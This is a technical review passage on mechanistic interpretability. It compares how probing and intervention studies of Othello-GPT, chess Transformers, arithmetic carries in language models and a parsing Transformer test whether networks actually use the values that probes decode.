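In base conversion, probes could decode a quotient, but the tested route did not carry it to the answer. Studies of board games, decimal arithmetic and parsing have had mixed results. They are easier to compare if we know what each probe predicted, what it was compared with, how the researchers intervened and whether the output changed as predicted.

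### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a Transformer that predicts the next move from the list of moves so far. The version in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has 8 layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or a board.

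In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square of an Othello board was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that MLP probes misclassified 1.7% of squares with the trained network and 26.2% with a randomly initialised one. Linear probes did poorly. Training the network clearly mattered, but the MLP probes might have worked out some of the disc flips themselves.

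The intervention was therefore the more important evidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Suppose four neighbouring squares in a row contain, in order, one of the player's own discs, two of the opponent's and an empty square. A disc placed there would enclose the two opposing discs, so the move is legal. If an edit turns the disc next to the empty square into the player's own, the move no longer encloses anything in that row, and the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

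In 2023, Nanda and colleagues used linear probes with the more readable labels "mine" and "yours". Adding a probe's direction to the activations also changed the predicted moves as expected. Using linear probes largely answered the worry that an MLP probe might simulate the game's flips itself from copies of the moves, because a linear probe cannot do this.

Garg later measured how much of the board one can predict without any flips. The richest of three summaries of the moves recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player had, and how long ago. This describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. Predictors using this summary set the floor, and the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board:

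| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Floor from disc placement | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty, best linear or MLP | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe did worse than the best predictor that uses only disc placement and ignores flips. The comparison is slightly unfair because that predictor was nonlinear, but even a linear one reached 0.76. The linear mine/theirs probe did far better than disc placement alone allows, so the network's activations must reflect most of the flips.

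*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a similar requirement, counting a world model as learned only if no function as simple as the probe can compute the same values from the input. The mine/theirs board appears to meet this requirement, but a quotient that a linear probe can calculate from copied digits does not. The earlier edits test whether the network uses the board, which Garg's comparison does not.

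Yuan and Søgaard compared the activations of seven language models trained on Othello. After alignment, the models' representations were very similar, which the researchers consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But different models could all encode the same unused information, so similarity can't replace an intervention as a test of use.

### One network, several games

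In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it. One version deletes enclosed discs instead of flipping them and has different rules for legal moves. The researchers fitted separate board probes for each game, then used one game's probe to edit the network's representation of the board in the other.

For each edit, they added the probe's direction for a changed square to the activations at all eight layers. Probes from the wrong game worked nearly as well as probes from the right one, even for the disc-deleting version, where the average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was only about 0.67. This suggests that the network uses much of the same board representation for both games. Successful steering also does not identify one exact direction, since a fairly different one can have almost the same effect.

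Editing every layer makes it harder for later layers to undo the change, but Chawla and colleagues warn that it may be stronger than necessary. Their main comparison was with no intervention, so it does not show what effect a random edit of the same size would have.

They also tested a version with the usual rules but scrambled move tokens. The board probes for the two versions were no more alike than random ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. They then learned a single rotation of the activations. When they applied it to ordinary games, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly at every layer but the last. The two games' representations were therefore interchangeable after rotation, although their probe directions had seemed unrelated.

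### Chess

Board probes have weaker support in chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 Transformers on chess games and played legal moves against them to provoke illegal replies. One attack chose moves that made an illegal reply most likely, and another chose moves that maximised the error of a linear board probe at the last layer. If the model relied on the board state that the probe decoded, increasing the probe's error should also cause illegal moves.

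For a model trained on 10 million random games, the attack on the probe succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random legal moves and 97.2% for the direct search for illegal replies. When the attack on the probe worked, only 14.4% of the illegal replies would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so most were illegal on that board too.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probes have a limited causal connection to the moves, though in their abstract they deny any causal role in most of the models. The evidence supports only the claim that this connection is weak at the last layer. A model could use an accurate board and still work out the legal moves incorrectly. It could also finish using the board before the last layer, and in Othello-GPT, Garg's best probes read layers 5 and 6 of 8.

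Balogh and Jelasity also compared the directions in which changing the activation changes the probe's error and the move predictor's error fastest. These directions were almost perpendicular on average, which they interpret as a sign that the two tasks use separate parts of the activation. But the directions would also be almost perpendicular on average if both tasks used the same part and the directions agreed in some positions and opposed each other in others. Replacing one board representation with another would test the connection more directly, as it did in Othello.

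### Carries in addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied carries in Olmo-3-7B, a language model with public checkpoints from several stages of training. Dalton fitted linear probes to an early checkpoint, trained on example answers, and to the final one, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. At the last token of the prompt, probes predicted the carry into a column with an average accuracy of 71.1% for the early checkpoint and 73.8% for the final one. Always giving the more common answer would score 57.3%.

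The similar scores suggest that the later training changed little about how readable the carries were. They are not evidence that either checkpoint computes carries, because a linear classifier can do that from copied digits. If a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits and a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, there is a carry into the hundreds column exactly when

10(a₁ + b₁) + (a₀ + b₀) ≥ 100.

The probes may also have missed information, as Dalton fitted them to at most 192 problems with 4,096 coordinates per activation.

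Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 38 + 45 = 83, for example, removing the carry from the ones column should change the answer to 73. Dalton chose problems in which changing a carry should likewise alter just one digit, and tried three methods:

| Method | Result, early checkpoint | Result, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction | Odds of the predicted answer rose by about 0.4% | Odds fell by about 0.2% |
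| Swapping a learned part of the activation | Predicted answer in 1.6% of pairs | Predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs |
| Swapping whole activations at eight tokens | Predicted answer in 0% of pairs | Predicted answer in 0% of pairs |

Both steering results are measured relative to random directions, and neither differs reliably from zero. The learned swap covered about half of the activation's dimensions and still mostly failed, even on the pairs used to choose it. The eight-token swap replaced the activations at layer 27 of 32, just before the model wrote the calculation for the relevant column. Dalton had chosen this location by testing 31 layer boundaries on 16 other problems.

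Dalton does not conclude that the model ignores carries, because the carry may be encoded nonlinearly or spread over more tokens and layers. The model could also have recalculated it from the original digits, which remained available outside the eight tokens. In a small follow-up with 15 pairs of the model's own solutions, swapping the whole activation raised the odds of the predicted digit by roughly 30% but had little effect on the full answer.

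Written reasoning had a clearer effect. Dalton took ten problems that both the early and final checkpoints could solve unaided, and gave each checkpoint a complete but wrong solution written by the early one. The early checkpoint repeated the wrong answer in all ten problems, and the final checkpoint did so in seven. This shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the carries in that reasoning do, because the model could have copied other digits from the text.

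Blocking attention to a sentence that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random sentence. When Dalton also blocked the preceding sentence, which established the carry, the final checkpoint changed its answer more often than it did with random pairs of sentences. The model may have been able to recover the carry from the earlier sentence. But blocking both also disturbed other digits, so the effect was not specific to the carry.

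### A carry that a swap can change

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a more successful test in a small Transformer trained on multiplication. Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1 because each column adds several products. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the position that predicts a digit, then ran the last layer to finish the calculation.

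If the activation contains the carry, reducing the carry by Δ should change the digit d to

(d − Δ) mod 10.

Replacing a carry of 10 with one of 5, for instance, should turn a 3 into an 8. The researchers tested several carry differences, and the output shifted as predicted in column 3 but only partially in columns 4 to 6. They attribute the partial shifts to the carry still being at the neighbouring position at that layer. A swap can therefore seem to fail because the value has not yet moved from the neighbouring position.

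### Arithmetic by heuristics

A model might also add correctly without computing a separate carry. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem. For 38 + 45, one neuron might raise the probability of answers in the eighties and another might raise the probability of answers ending in 3, making 83 the most likely answer.

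*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises causal evidence that deleting arithmetic heuristic neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. This is good evidence that arithmetic depends on these neurons, but deletion alone cannot show that each one implements its supposed heuristic.

A linear probe could still decode a carry from such a model. In this example, subtracting the two numbers' tens digits from the answer's tens digit gives the carry: 8 − 3 − 4 = 1. The probe can do this subtraction even if no part of the model used a carry.

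*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested competing explanations of how models compare quantities with units, by predicting the models' answers and by swapping learned parts of their activations. The paper favours heuristics as the explanation, but notes that its methods cannot rule out exact computation and that a model might use both.

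The same possibility applies to board games. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which found that the network's model of the board is fragmented. The successful edits are compatible with this finding, because they show that the network uses its model of the board but don't show that it calculates every flip with one general rule.

### The geometry of arithmetic

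Other researchers look for shapes in a model's activations, such as circles or helices on which successive numbers lie. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested whether the quantities that probes decode are represented in such shapes. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia, always using the activations at the "=" sign before the answer.

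The four tests were whether a quantity was decodable, whether its values formed a recognisable shape, whether the shape remained after related quantities were removed, and whether editing it affected the answer. Decodability was judged by comparing the average activations for different values against a baseline with shuffled labels. Without preprocessing, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity met this standard. Across all preprocessing settings, 1,330 combinations qualified for the third test, but only 46 passed all four.

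For 19% of the 1,330 shapes, the evidence became stronger after the removal, so the researchers said the quantity "owned" the shape. They called the other shapes "inherited". All 217 shapes for carries and answer digits were inherited.

However, the test is sometimes almost impossible to pass for these quantities. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the ones digits is 21, which determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2. The average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the activations for ones-digit products ending in 1. Removing the directions that encode the product therefore also removes those that encode the last digit. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues expected this result, so the zero out of 217 is weak evidence about whether the models compute carries.

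Erasing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and erasing only the directions the shape occupied lowered it by 7.7. Quantities with their own shapes passed the threshold for a causal effect about as often (41%) as those with inherited shapes (42%).

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues also replaced these directions with those from another problem, which moved the model's output towards that problem's answer. The directions therefore influence the output, but the experiment does not test whether the model uses a particular step of an algorithm, because any information about the other answer in those directions could cause the shift.

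### Parsing

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studied a more elaborate algorithm. In its artificial language, each hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below, and after three rounds of expansion only visible tokens remain. The Transformer receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

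The inside–outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction. Its inside pass calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence, starting with short stretches and combining them into longer ones. The outside pass then goes from longer stretches to shorter ones, using the rest of the sentence to predict the missing token.

Parley trained the network on sentences with mixed structures and tested it on those in which every symbol expands into three. Its loss fell in stages that Parley could calculate in advance. The last few tokens alone don't show whether the final three or the final two form a unit, and a network that uses only those tokens has an expected loss of about 1.21. If the network also identifies the preceding three tokens as a unit, it can determine that the final three form one too. About two candidates then remain for the last token, and the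 loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

Linear probes began to recover the hidden symbol above the preceding three tokens as the loss approached 0.69, and recovered symbols that cover longer stretches at the corresponding later stages of training. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the probe for the most abstract of the three symbols tested reached its full accuracy around the middle layer. The second half of each network gradually improved the prediction of the last token, much as an outside pass would.

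The earlier checkpoints are a useful baseline because they have the same architecture and inputs, so neither the architecture nor the inputs can explain why a symbol becomes readable later. The falling loss shows something that probes alone cannot: the network is using more of the sentence's structure, since it could not predict so well otherwise. But it could use that structure in a different form from the one the probe reads.

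Parley's main text relies on probes and loss curves and reports no causal test of the hidden symbols. A researcher could swap in the activation for a different hidden symbol and check whether the predicted tokens change as the inside–outside algorithm requires. Without such a test, the results show that the right variables appear at the right times, but not that the network combines them as the algorithm does.

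### Why some cases hold up

The main cases differ both in what the researchers compared and in how they intervened:

| Values probed | Main comparison | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board, mine/theirs | Disc placement without flips | Editing squares | Moves followed the edited board |
| Chess board | Attacks that ignore the probe | None on activations | Weak link at the last layer |
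| Carries in Olmo-3 | Most common answer | Steering and swaps | Predicted answers rare or absent |
| Carries in multiplication | Digit predicted for each carry | Whole-activation swap | Worked in column 3, partly in columns 4–6 |
| Quantities in two-digit arithmetic | Shuffled values and random directions | Erasure and partial swaps | Answers changed, but no step-by-step prediction tested |
| Hidden symbols in parsing | Earlier checkpoints | None | Use not tested |

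The evidence is strongest for the Othello board and the multiplication carry because researchers changed a value and predicted a specific new output. The intervention also has to change the value before the network has finished using it. In Merin's test with capital cities, for instance, changing the country worked at the city's name but not at the end of the prompt.

The successful cases also involve values that later layers could not easily compute from the inputs. An Othello board depends on a long series of flips, and a multiplication carry depends on products of digits. A carry in addition requires only a weighted sum and a threshold, so a network gains less by storing it separately. But a value that is hard to compute is not guaranteed to be used. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion network, the power B^D is not a simple sum of functions of B and D either, and the tested route did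 not transmit it.

A failed steering attempt is weaker evidence against use than a failed swap of the whole state, because steering depends on having found the right direction and strength. Suppose a network adding 38 and 45 first stores copies of the ones digits as (8, 5) and calculates the carry later. A linear probe for the carry finds the direction (1, 1). When there is no carry, the ones digits add up to 6 on average, so steering to that average changes (8, 5) to (4.5, 1.5). The network then calculates a ones digit of 6 and no carry, so it answers 76 instead of the predicted 73, and the steering fails even though the answer depends on the carry.

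Replacing the whole state avoids this problem. Swapping in the ones digits from 32 + 41, (2, 1), produces the same last digit as 8 + 5 but no carry, and the network answers 73. If such a swap had no effect, the output would not depend on anything in the replaced state, unless another part of the network compensated. But a successful swap does not show that the state contains a carry, since this one works even though the network stores only the digits at that point.

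By this standard, Dalton's steering result is weak evidence against the use of carries. The eight-token swap is stronger evidence, but it left the rest of the prompt and the earlier layers unchanged. Darade and Thorat's swap is stronger still, because it replaced everything the output read from one token.
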